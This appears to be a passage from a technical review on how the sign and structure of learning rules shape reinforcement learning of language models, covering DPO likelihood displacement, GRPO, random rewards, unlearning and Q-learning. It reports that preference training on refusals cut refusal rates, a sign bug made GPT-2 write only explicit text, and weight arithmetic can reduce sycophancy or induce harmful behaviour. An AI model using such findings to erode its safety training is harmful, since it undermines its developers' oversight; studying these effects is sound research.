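Shared parameters can also move a behaviour against the sign of its update when the context stays the same. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reduced DPO to one prompt and two one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never" rose.

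Likelihood displacement is a fall in the preferred answer's probability. A language model computes each word's logit as the dot product of an internal state with that word's vector. Suppose each vector has a single entry: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. A move of +1 lowers the logit of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the gap widens as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1. The more meaning two answers share, the more of it cancels in the difference between their vectors, and what remains can point towards a third answer.

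For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred answer and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A high score predicts displacement. When they trained models on batches of 512 examples chosen at different levels of the score, a higher score always meant a larger fall in the preferred answers' log-probability. The edit distance between the two answers had almost no predictive value.

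Training two chat models to refuse harmful requests made them refuse less often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and refusals counted as better. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and training favoured one refusal over the other. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B. Training on only the 5% of examples with the lowest scores prevented the fall.

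### Penalties on nearly correct answers

Both studies examined DPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of the same problem in GRPO, even though GRPO trains a model by comparing a group of its own responses. They took mathematics questions on which a model got some of eight attempts right and some wrong. For each question, they reset the model, made a single GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct attempts.

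Some correct attempts barely became more likely, and others became less likely. When the experimenters set every negative advantage to zero, the likelihood of correct attempts rose much more, by several times as much for many questions. The negative updates that caused the problem came mostly from wrong attempts that were nearly right, or that reached the right answer in the wrong format. Penalising such an attempt also penalises the reasoning it shares with the correct ones.

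The test is limited because it scores the same responses used in the update. A model can memorise a correct solution without becoming more likely to solve the problem another way. Over a full training run, removing the negative advantages lowered one model's average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues therefore kept the negative advantages but weakened them on the tokens that most harmed correct attempts, which improved results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

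*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call a search engine as they work. Wrong responses do more damage when they resemble correct ones or when the model had given them a low probability. The second condition matches the three-button program, in which penalising the rare button C hurt B, while penalising the common button A helped B.

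### Flawed actions that spread

A penalty can also fail to suppress an action if rewards from similar situations raise the action's probability more than the penalty lowers it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, using ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. Agents trained with GRPO often repeat useless actions. The usual explanation was that a useless action in a successful run is rewarded along with the rest of the run.

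Liu and colleagues objected that such actions also occur in failed runs. Suppose an action raises the chance of failure by r, and the agent takes it in a fraction q of its runs. The success rate of those runs is r(1 − q) below the average for all runs. The action's expected advantage, weighted by how often it occurs, is −qr(1 − q), which is negative unless the agent always or never takes it. In their data, repetition was more common in failed runs, yet some repetitions became more entrenched during training.

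They attribute this to gradient coupling, in which updates for one situation change behaviour in another. Successive prompts in ALFWorld are nearly identical, and there are few actions to choose from. When they made one update on a single prompt and action, the probabilities of actions under other prompts shifted noticeably, and the probability of the same action shifted most.

When two situations share parameters, a reward in one can outweigh a penalty in the other. For example, an agent might repeat its last action with probability 0.5 in both a kitchen and a hallway. The log-odds of repeating are the dot product of two shared parameters with a description of the room, (1, 0) for the kitchen and (0.8, 0.6) for the hallway. Repeating earns an advantage of +1 in the kitchen and −0.5 in the hallway. With a learning rate of 1, the hallway penalty lowers the log-odds of repeating there by 0.25,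 but the kitchen reward raises them by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The log-odds rise by 0.15 overall, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action in the hallway despite the penalty.

Liu and colleagues model the outside push as a constant, c, working against a penalty of qr(1 − q), where q is the action's probability. The penalty is greatest at q = 0.5 and then weakens as the action becomes more common, so they describe everything above 0.5 as a danger zone. In their model, however, the threshold for the action taking over is usually higher. If r = 0.2 and c = 0.03, an action that starts below about 82% settles at about 18%, while one that starts above 82% takes over completely. If c exceeds r/4, which is 0.05 here, the action takes over from any starting point. Either way, a flawed action is easier to control if it starts out rare, and the experimenters found that good preparation before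 reinforcement learning sped up training considerably.

They also offer a theorem that a flawed action can never gain on a good one in a three-action case, which is meant to rule out squeezing as the cause. The exact REINFORCE update for the three buttons is a counterexample, because A, which fails one time in twenty, gained on B, which never fails. A weaker form of their wider conclusion still holds, because B wins in the end. Squeezing can delay the removal of a flawed action, but it takes something like coupling to keep the action permanently.

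Deng and colleagues' remedy did not transfer to these tasks. Liu and colleagues report that the tokens shared by good and bad actions express the agent's plan, so weakening the penalties on those tokens was much like removing them. They instead trained the agent to label actions as good or bad alongside its main task, to make its internal states for the two differ more and their gradients overlap less.

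### Learning from successes or failures alone

These results might suggest dropping the penalties. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for shortening a model's reasoning that drops them in its first phase, on the grounds that wrong answers resemble right ones, and restores them in its second. Others have argued the opposite, notably Zhu, Xia and colleagues in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025).

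In the simplest setting, a learner that receives 1 for each success and 0 for each failure has the same expected update as one that receives 0 for each success and −1 for each failure, because their rewards differ by a constant. With the success rates used above, that update changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.060, +0.027 and −0.087.

Any difference in results must therefore come from something the average leaves out, such as the variation among individual updates, the reuse of old samples or the limits on step size. A success on A raises A to 0.79 and cuts B to 0.14, even though B never fails, whereas a failure on A raises both B and C. A model that learns only from its successes may keep strengthening the first solution it finds, which would fit the small loss that Deng and colleagues measured.

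*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) compares the gradients from samples with negative and positive advantages. It takes the 128 strongest gradient directions in each layer and measures the average angle between those from each group and those from the full data. The negative samples were closer to the full data, at 28.0°, than the positive ones, at 40.5°. The gradients were similar in size, at 92% of the full gradient for negative samples and 122% for positive ones. The paper concludes that correcting errors steers learning more than reinforcing successes does, and that penalties encourage variety by spreading probability over the alternatives.

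The measurement shows only that the negative samples act on much the same features of the network as the full update does. Multiplying a gradient by −1 leaves its strongest directions unchanged, so the measured angle would be the same whether the negative samples pushed along the total update or against it. The claim about variety also depends on which behaviour is penalised. Penalising common behaviour spreads probability, but the squeezing results show that penalising rare behaviour concentrates it.

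### Whether the policy gradient is the best direction

In *Delightful Policy Gradient*, Osband (2026) criticises the standard update more generally for weighting each action by its advantage while ignoring how likely the action was. A rare failure can then distort the update's direction, even though the policy already avoids that action and gains little from avoiding it further.

Osband's method multiplies each term of the update by a gate between 0 and 1:

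gate = σ(advantage × surprisal), where surprisal = −log π(a) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

For an action with a probability of 0.01, the gate is 0.99 if the advantage is +1 and 0.01 if it is −1. Common actions have a gate near one half whatever their advantage. Since the gate is never negative, it doesn't change the sign of any update. When the three-button program presses C and receives −1, the gate is 0.09, and B's probability falls to 0.196 instead of 0.144.

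When a learner faces many problems at once, the standard update weights each problem's gradient, on average, by the current chance of solving it. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, their weights are in a ratio of 9 to 1. A supervised learner, which sees the correct answers, weights them equally. The gate reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1. Because the gate changes the expected direction of the update, collecting more samples would not give the standard method the same benefit.

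Osband illustrates the imbalance with a classifier that devotes more of its update to an image it gets right 99% of the time than to one it gets right half the time. The nearly solved image does get more weight, but it doesn't change the model more, because its gradient is tiny. The imbalance instead shrinks the updates from problems the model almost never solves, whose large gradients get almost no weight.

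In one experiment, a network guessed handwritten digits and learned only whether each guess was right. The gated method closed roughly half the gap between the standard update and supervised learning, and it still outperformed the standard update when the network made 100 guesses per image. On 28 simulated control tasks, it was never the worst method. Osband leaves open whether the gated method is guaranteed to converge and whether it helps in training large language models.

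The standard direction is still right for its own objective. Osband proves that, for a small step of fixed length, it raises the total chance of success faster than any other direction. The supervised direction does the same for the sum of the logarithms of those chances, which gives far more weight to improving on problems where success is very unlikely. The dispute is over which of the many uphill directions, all compatible with a plus sign, leads to the best policy after thousands of steps.

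### What a prediction needs besides the sign

To predict how a behaviour b will change, one has to add up the effects of every sample in the batch:

change in log π(b) ≈ s × α × Σ A(a) × K(b, a).

The sum depends on which behaviours the data contains, how each scored against its baseline and how strongly each one's gradient overlaps with that of b. The overlaps depend on the current probabilities and the network's internal states, so they change during training. The approximation becomes inaccurate when steps are large, and limits on step size can remove some samples from the sum.

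The sign of the learning rule still multiplies the whole expression. Reversing it for a given batch reverses every small change, including the unwanted ones, just as rewarding C raised B where penalising C had lowered it. But checking the sign would not have revealed that the chat models would stop refusing, because their training widened every gap it was supposed to widen. The problem could have been predicted from the similarity between the two refusals in each pair.

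## Experiments with reversed, random and subtracted training signals

If the sign of the learning rule sets the direction of optimisation, reversing it should make training favour low-scoring behaviour, and random rewards should give training no direction. Both have happened in the training of language models, though the reversal was accidental. Researchers have also taken the overall change that training made to a model's parameters and subtracted it.

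### A reversed reward at OpenAI

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. For each passage, human labellers picked the most positive of four continuations. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, and GPT-2 then learned to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that a code change once reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed the error only after the run had finished.

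The surprising part is that the text was fluent. A language model that pursues a reward model's score without restraint usually stops writing sentences, and one such run of theirs ended in strings like "easily easily easily". To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. It holds the policy π near the original model ρ by charging for the divergence between them:

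KL = the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over responses y that the policy writes.

The divergence is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. With r(y) for the reward model's score and β for the strength of the penalty, the full reward is

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y)).

The policy that maximises this average gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Gibberish has a tiny probability under ρ, so it stays rare unless its score is extremely high.

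Suppose the model has only three possible continuations. A cheerful sentence has an original probability of 60% and a score of +1, an explicit one has 39.9% and −2, and a line of gibberish has 0.1% and 0. With β = 1, the four combinations of signs have these best policies:

| Score | KL term | Quantity maximised | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | Penalty | r − KL | Cheerful 97%, explicit 3% |
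| Reversed | Penalty | −r − KL | Explicit 93%, cheerful 7% |
| As intended | Bonus | r + KL | Gibberish 100% |
| Reversed | Bonus | −r + KL | Gibberish 100% |

When the KL term is a bonus, the best policy puts all its probability on one response, which is gibberish because gibberish is so improbable under ρ. A real run might settle on something else first, but a language model can produce far more improbable responses than fluent ones.

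The reported output fits only if the score was reversed and the KL penalty still worked, which is harder to reconcile with the paper's wording. Ziegler and colleagues write that reversing the reward would usually give incoherent text, "but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". If each term changed sign once, the penalty became a bonus and the model should have drifted into gibberish. The wording makes sense if one reversal applied to the whole of R, including the penalty, and another applied only to the penalty and restored its sign. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the bug in nearly the same words. Neither account includes the faulty code, so this explanation is a reconstruction.

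The automatic control of β makes a bonus for divergence even less likely. For this task, the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target, multiplying it each time by a number between 0.98 and 1.02, which can never change its sign. If there had been a bonus, this procedure would have raised β as the model drifted, increasing the reward for drifting further.

The incident therefore reversed the score relative to the penalty, whereas a clean reversal of the learning rule (the table's last row) would have reversed both terms. It still supports the claim about sign in an important respect, because the labellers' dislike of explicit text did nothing to discourage it once the score had the wrong sign. But it was a single unplanned run, and Ziegler and colleagues report no learning curves or repeat runs. Strong optimisation often narrows what a model writes, so the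 sign may explain why the text was bad but not fully why it was all of one kind.

The same paper contains a smaller sign error. Its printed loss for the reward model is the logarithm of the probability given to the labellers' choice, but the minus sign is missing. Minimising the formula as printed would give the labellers' favourites the lowest scores, and a policy trained on those scores with a working penalty would again write what the labellers liked least. The paper's successful runs imply that the code had the right sign.

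### Sign changes in ordinary training

Some advantages change sign in every run, even when nobody has made a mistake. Many implementations of PPO standardise the advantages in each small batch, much as GRPO standardises the rewards in a group. Byun and Perrault (2024), in *Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks*, found that this often changed the sign of more than 5% of advantages in Atari video games, and usually more than 10% in simulated robot movement. They regard these changes as noise that can make a policy learn in the wrong direction, so they added a loss term adapted from research on mislabelled data. It improved results in games, robot control and text generation.

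However, these changes, like any shift of the baseline, leave the average update almost unchanged, so a 10% rate of sign changes doesn't mean that a tenth of the training is reversed. The added loss term may have helped for some other reason.

### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Random rewards test the claim differently, because they contain no information about which behaviour is better. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried them on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The usual method gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and updates the model with GRPO. They replaced this correctness check with several alternatives and trained for 300 steps. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

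| Reward | Which responses earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Those matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

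The gains depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved under every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when the reward tracked correct answers. Under the spurious rewards, Meta's Llama models improved little or got worse.

For the "incorrect" reward, the experimenters kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that answer. Every other response earned 0, whether right or wrong. This reward is therefore not the correct one reversed, and its success doesn't refute the claim about sign. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the rewarded answers were nearly right, so the reward reinforced mostly sound reasoning. A response also had to state an answer clearly to earn anything, much as under the format reward.

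The random result is harder to explain. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when rewards are random, the average advantage of any response is zero, even if most of the rewarded responses happen to be correct. In plain REINFORCE, this makes the expected update zero, whichever sign the rule has. The gains still appeared when the chance of a reward was 70%, 50%, 30% or 0.1%. They vanished only when no response was ever rewarded, because every advantage was then zero.

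### How clipping can give noise a direction

Shao and colleagues' explanation rests on a part of GRPO that REINFORCE lacks. PPO and GRPO use each batch of responses for several updates, eight in this experiment. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. Both methods therefore track, for each token,

ratio = current probability / probability when the response was written,

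and they maximise the smaller of two quantities:

ratio × A and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A.

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces a number outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With the usual ε of 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes 1.2, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping was meant to keep any one batch from changing the policy too much.

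With random rewards, positive advantages push a token's probability up by an average amount μ, and negative ones push it down by the same amount. Outside the clipping range, clipping removes one of these two pushes.

| Ratio | Push from positive advantages | Push from negative advantages | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +μ | 0 | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | +μ | −μ | None |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −μ | Down |

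On its own, the downward push only returns tokens to their old probabilities. The bias towards likely tokens arises because the push applies only when a token's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, and no probability can exceed 1. A token that started at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, so it never receives the push, and neither does any other token that started above 1/1.2, or about 83%. A token that started at 0.02 receives it as soon as chance carries it above 0.024. Accidental gains by rare tokens therefore tend to disappear, while those of very common tokens can remain.

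In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the common behaviour was writing Python code, which happened to be useful. Before training, 65% of the model's responses contained code, although it could not run it. Responses with code were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to about 96%. If both kinds of response had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised overall accuracy only to about 59.5%, so roughly half of the 21-point gain must have had another cause.

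Shao and colleagues also increased the use of code without any training, by making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python. Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. This is good evidence that more code helps the first model, though it doesn't explain why training on random signals made it write more code.

Two kinds of run tested the role of clipping. One kind switched clipping off, and the other made only one update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1. In both, accuracy and the use of code no longer rose steadily. But results varied widely among the runs with clipping switched off, and some reached high scores by chance. The single-update runs also made only an eighth as many updates, which weakens the comparison.

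Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that simpler policy-gradient methods left performance flat under random rewards, as expected when the average update is zero, whereas PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. In their test on a small choice problem without a language model, GRPO drifted towards the options that were likely at the start, but REINFORCE did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains. When they repeated the experiment, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with it got worse. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the model can't learn anything useful from the correction.

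The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a different direction each time, so its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of updates. If the correction always pointed the same way, it would overtake noise 17 times its size after about 290 (17²) updates. The improvement without clipping is a more serious objection, because it means clipping can't be necessary for a gain.

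Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong. A version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training without clipping. Its gradients then grew out of control and its performance fell sharply. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no comparable gain. In their mathematical analysis, random rewards remove some of the reinforcement that correct responses would otherwise receive. For a group of G responses of which n are correct, the expected loss is n(G − n)/G, which shrinks as a strong model's n approaches G.

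But n(G − n)/G is also the total reinforcement that correct responses would have received from accurate rewards. With random rewards, they lose all of it on average, however accurate the model is. In a group of 16 with 12 correct responses, the expected loss is 3 out of 3. The account can explain why a very accurate model's scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise.

### Memorised answers

The benchmark may account for much of the gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. It had evidently been trained on many of the MATH-500 problems,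 probably with their solutions, before the experiment began.

Format also accounted for some of the improvement. The base Qwen models scored much worse with the official chat template, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only returned the model to how well it already performed without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several such papers with official or standardised evaluations, and argue that low baselines had exaggerated the gains. Shao and colleagues themselves found that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise the model's starting score considerably.

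To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Accurate rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. These results are evidence against the idea that the model's mathematical ability alone lets it improve with random rewards, at least on problems this hard.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of retrieval inside the Qwen model. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gives a text a higher probability. During training on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the question and answer together rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Copying internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original one, at layers up to about the twentieth, restored much of the accuracy. The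 researchers could also raise or lower the model's scores on contaminated benchmarks by strengthening or weakening particular units in those layers.

This is strong evidence that training made stored answers easier to retrieve, but it does not explain why uninformative rewards pushed the model towards retrieval. Wu and colleagues attribute the push to clipping, arguing that memorised answers consist of very likely tokens. Contamination and clipping are compatible explanations, because contamination accounts for what became more frequent and clipping for why it did.

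Chen and colleagues take the gain in their Llama model as evidence that contamination isn't the cause, but they also report signs of contamination in both its base model and its teacher model. They also failed to improve the smaller Qwen model, which may be contaminated too. This suggests that memorised answers aren't enough to produce a gain, but it doesn't show that a gain can occur without them.

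*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, treats the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Shao and colleagues have become more cautious, and in the February 2026 revision of their abstract they say the large gains from random rewards don't reflect genuine improvements in capability. The main consequence for the claim about sign is that a learning rule can contain terms whose direction the rewards don't determine. These terms are usually a small correction when the rewards are informative, but they may be the only consistent influence on training when the rewards are noise.

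Wu and colleagues also tested a true reversal, which the "incorrect" reward only resembled, by replacing each reward R with 1 − R on their arithmetic problems. The group's mean becomes 1 minus the old mean and the standard deviation stays the same, so every GRPO advantage changes sign but keeps its magnitude. The model's performance collapsed rapidly. Random rewards on the same problems caused instability but no such collapse, so noise alone can't account for it. It is unclear from the scores whether the model learned to produce wrong answers or lost the ability to calculate, since both would earn almost nothing under the original reward.

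### Subtracting what a model has learned

The same ambiguity arises when researchers try to undo learning. Machine unlearning aims to make a model forget particular material, such as private data. Ordinary training on a text lowers the loss −log π(text) by gradient descent. The simplest form of unlearning climbs that loss instead:

change in θ = −α × ∇log π(text).

Gradient ascent on the loss for a fixed text is the REINFORCE update for that text with a reward of −1. Ordinary training has a natural end because the loss can't fall below zero, but the loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering the text's probability after it has become very unlikely. The side effects on other text build up until the model may no longer write coherently.

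Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, slow this collapse by multiplying each gradient by a weight:

weight = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β),

where π₀ is the text's probability before unlearning and β is a positive setting. The weight starts at 1 and approaches zero as the text disappears. With β = 1, it is 0.18 once the text has become ten times less likely. The update keeps its negative sign throughout, but it fades when its work is done.

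Successful unlearning removes a behaviour without specifying a replacement. If a model is trained to forget a telephone number, for example, there is no opposite number for it to recite, so what it writes instead depends on which other responses share parameters with the forgotten text. A low probability of reciting the number doesn't prove that the information is gone, because the model may still store it but be unlikely to express it.

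Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, reversed a finished change instead of the rule that produced it. They trained a model on some task and subtracted its old parameters from its new ones:

τ = θ_trained − θ_original.

Adding this task vector to the original model's weights gives the trained model. Subtracting it gives θ_original − τ, a model whose weights have moved equally far in the opposite direction.

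Subtracting the change made by training from a model's starting parameters generally gives a different model from the one a reversed learning rule would have produced. For example, the two-button program with one parameter, payouts of 3 and 1 and a learning rate of 1 presses A 73% of the time when it starts at θ = 1. Ten updates with a plus sign raise this to 95%. Subtracting the resulting change in θ from its starting value gives 27%, whereas ten updates with a minus sign give 8%. The plus-sign updates became smaller as A became nearly certain, which left less change to subtract. The minus-sign updates were larger because they passed through the middle range of probabilities, and further updates would bring the probability of pressing A closer to zero.

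Ilharco and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. When they instead used gradient ascent on the same comments, perplexity rose above ten billion. Using a random vector did not change the toxicity, so the improvement depended on the direction of the change.

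The test counted toxic outputs, so it did not measure whether subtraction produced the opposite of toxicity. A model that writes neutral text scores as well as one that writes unusually kind text. A language model can be non-toxic in many ways, and subtracting the vector doesn't determine which one results.

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger (2025) trained one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then used the difference between the two copies' parameters as a direction. The subtraction cancels changes common to both copies, such as a shift in style caused by the training examples. By adding or subtracting this direction, they could reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and induce harmful behaviour. The method often carried over to new situations better than adding a vector to a model's internal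 activity did. Reversing the sign can be expected to produce the opposite behaviour here, because one copy was trained to show it.

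## Learning methods that put the direction somewhere else

REINFORCE and GRPO adjust a policy directly, so a single sign connects the rewards to the policy. Other methods use rewards to make predictions, label examples or inform a program while it runs. With these methods, turning a maximiser into a minimiser often means changing a sign other than that of the learning rule.

### Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, has no separate policy to adjust. The program keeps a value estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and it normally takes the action with the highest estimate. After each action it moves the estimate towards a target:

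new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × (target − old Q(s, a)), where target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′. If the action ends the task, the target is just r.

The plus sign in front of α makes the estimate more accurate by raising it when it is too low and lowering it when it is too high, so the sign does not favour high rewards over low ones. The table shows how an estimate changes from a starting value of 0 when the action always yields a reward of 1 and ends the task.

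| Updates made | Estimate with α = 0.5 | Estimate with α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −2.375 |

Each update multiplies the gap between the estimate and the reward by 1 − α, so any negative α makes the gap grow without limit. With α = 0.5 the gap halves at each update, and with α = −0.5 it grows by half.

A program with this fault does not learn to minimise reward. In the two-button example, A gives a reward of 3 and B gives 1. If both estimates start at 0 and α = −0.5, A's estimate falls faster because its reward is further from 0, so the program presses B more often at first. But each press of B lowers B's estimate too. Once B is about three presses ahead, the program alternates between the buttons for ever and averages a reward of 2, the same as pressing at random. If both estimates start at 10, the first press raises the estimate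 of whichever button the program tried, so it presses that button for ever. The outcome depends on the starting estimates and hardly at all on the rewards.

To get a minimiser, the engineer keeps the step size positive and replaces "highest estimate" with "lowest estimate". The estimates still approach 3 and 1, but the program now presses B. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that the estimates converge to the correct values for the best policy if the program keeps trying every action in every situation and stores a separate value for each. The proof also covers the minimising version, because minimising rewards r is the same as maximising rewards −r with every estimate negated.

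In REINFORCE, negating both the rewards and the learning rule leaves the update unchanged. In Q-learning, replacing the maximum with a minimum cancels the effect of negated rewards, but using a negative step size does not.

The maximum appears in the choice of action and in the target, and an engineer has to replace both. Suppose going left ends a game with a reward of 2, while going right leads to a choice between rewards of 0 and 5, with no discount.

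| Target uses | Choice uses | First move | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Maximum | Right | 5 |
| Minimum | Minimum | Right | 0 |
| Maximum | Minimum | Left | 2 |
| Minimum | Maximum | Left | 2 |

In the third row, the program picks the first move that is worst if it plays well afterwards. It avoids going right because that way leads to a 5. A fully trained Q-learner behaves this way if someone changes only how it picks actions, because its stored estimates already assume the best continuation. In the fourth row, the estimates assume bad play later, so the program takes the safe 2.

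### Actor-critic methods and planning

Actor-critic methods combine a policy, the actor, with a value estimate, the critic. Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009), in *Natural Actor–Critic Algorithms*, describe them as approximations to policy iteration, the classical procedure of evaluating a policy, improving it and evaluating it again. A simple version computes one error and uses it twice:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

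critic: new V(s) = old V(s) + β × δ

actor: change in θ = s × α × δ × ∇log π(a).

V(s) is the critic's estimate of the total future reward from situation s, β is the critic's step size, and s in the actor's line is the sign of the learning rule, as before. The critic's plus sign makes its prediction accurate, as in Q-learning, while the actor's sign sets the direction of optimisation. The critic's target contains no maximum, unlike Q-learning's, because the critic estimates how well the current policy does rather than how well the best one would do. Reversing only the actor's sign therefore gives a working minimiser, with a critic that correctly predicts its falling rewards.

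Reversing only the critic's sign drives its estimate away from the average reward. If the rewards average 2 and β = −0.5, an estimate that starts at 0 falls to about −13 after five presses and −113 after ten. In the two-button task the critic is only a baseline, so the actor's average update still points towards A. But δ is by then so large that, at even odds and with α = 0.1, a single press of either button would make that button almost certain from then on. The program therefore commits to A or B largely by chance. In longer tasks the average update can also point the wrong way, because the estimate V(s′) depends on the action just taken.

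A programmer can make an actor-critic method minimise reward by negating the rewards before computing δ. Flipping the sign of δ itself reverses the critic's update as well as the actor's, which breaks the critic.

Planning programs separate prediction from choice completely. Such a program may learn a model that predicts the next situation and the reward for each action, then use it to compare sequences of actions before making a move. Training only makes the model's predictions accurate. The search sets the direction by picking the sequence with the highest predicted return. In the game above, the three possible plans have predicted returns of 2, 0 and 5. If an engineer changes the search to pick the lowest, the program chooses the plan with a return of 0, without retraining and without the mixed result of an edited Q-learner.

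Programs for chess and similar games use one set of evaluations for both players, taking the maximum at their own moves and the minimum at their opponent's. A planner reversed to try to lose may do so poorly if its model learned from games in which it was trying to win, because those games contain few examples of the worst positions.

The search also needs no reward while it runs. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on whether AI systems could have good or bad feelings, Butlin uses the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. During play, AlphaGo receives no reward and does no learning, but its value network still affects which moves it makes by evaluating possible future positions.

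### Requesting a return

A policy can also learn from rewards by imitation alone. In 2019 Schmidhuber proposed *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, in which the reward becomes an input to the policy. The program treats each stretch of its past behaviour as a correct answer to a command such as "obtain this much reward in this much time". Supervised learning then trains the policy to output the action it actually took. A single run of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million such examples, one for every pair of start and end times.

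*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the loss for a single step as

L = ‖a − π(s, r)‖²,

where a is the action taken, s the situation and r the reward that followed. Since r stands among the inputs, the loss is just as low for a policy that reproduces bad behaviour when given a low r as for one that reproduces good behaviour when given a high r.

Suppose the two-button program first presses at random and then learns from the record. Every 3 in the record came from pressing A, and every 1 came from pressing B, so the trained policy presses A when the user requests 3 and B when the user requests 1. The same parameters can maximise or minimise reward, depending on what the user requests at run time.

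Reversing the learning rule would train the policy away from the recorded actions. With only two buttons, the policy would learn to press the other one, but with thousands of possible actions, the reversed rule doesn't determine which action the policy takes instead, and the same is true of unlearning.

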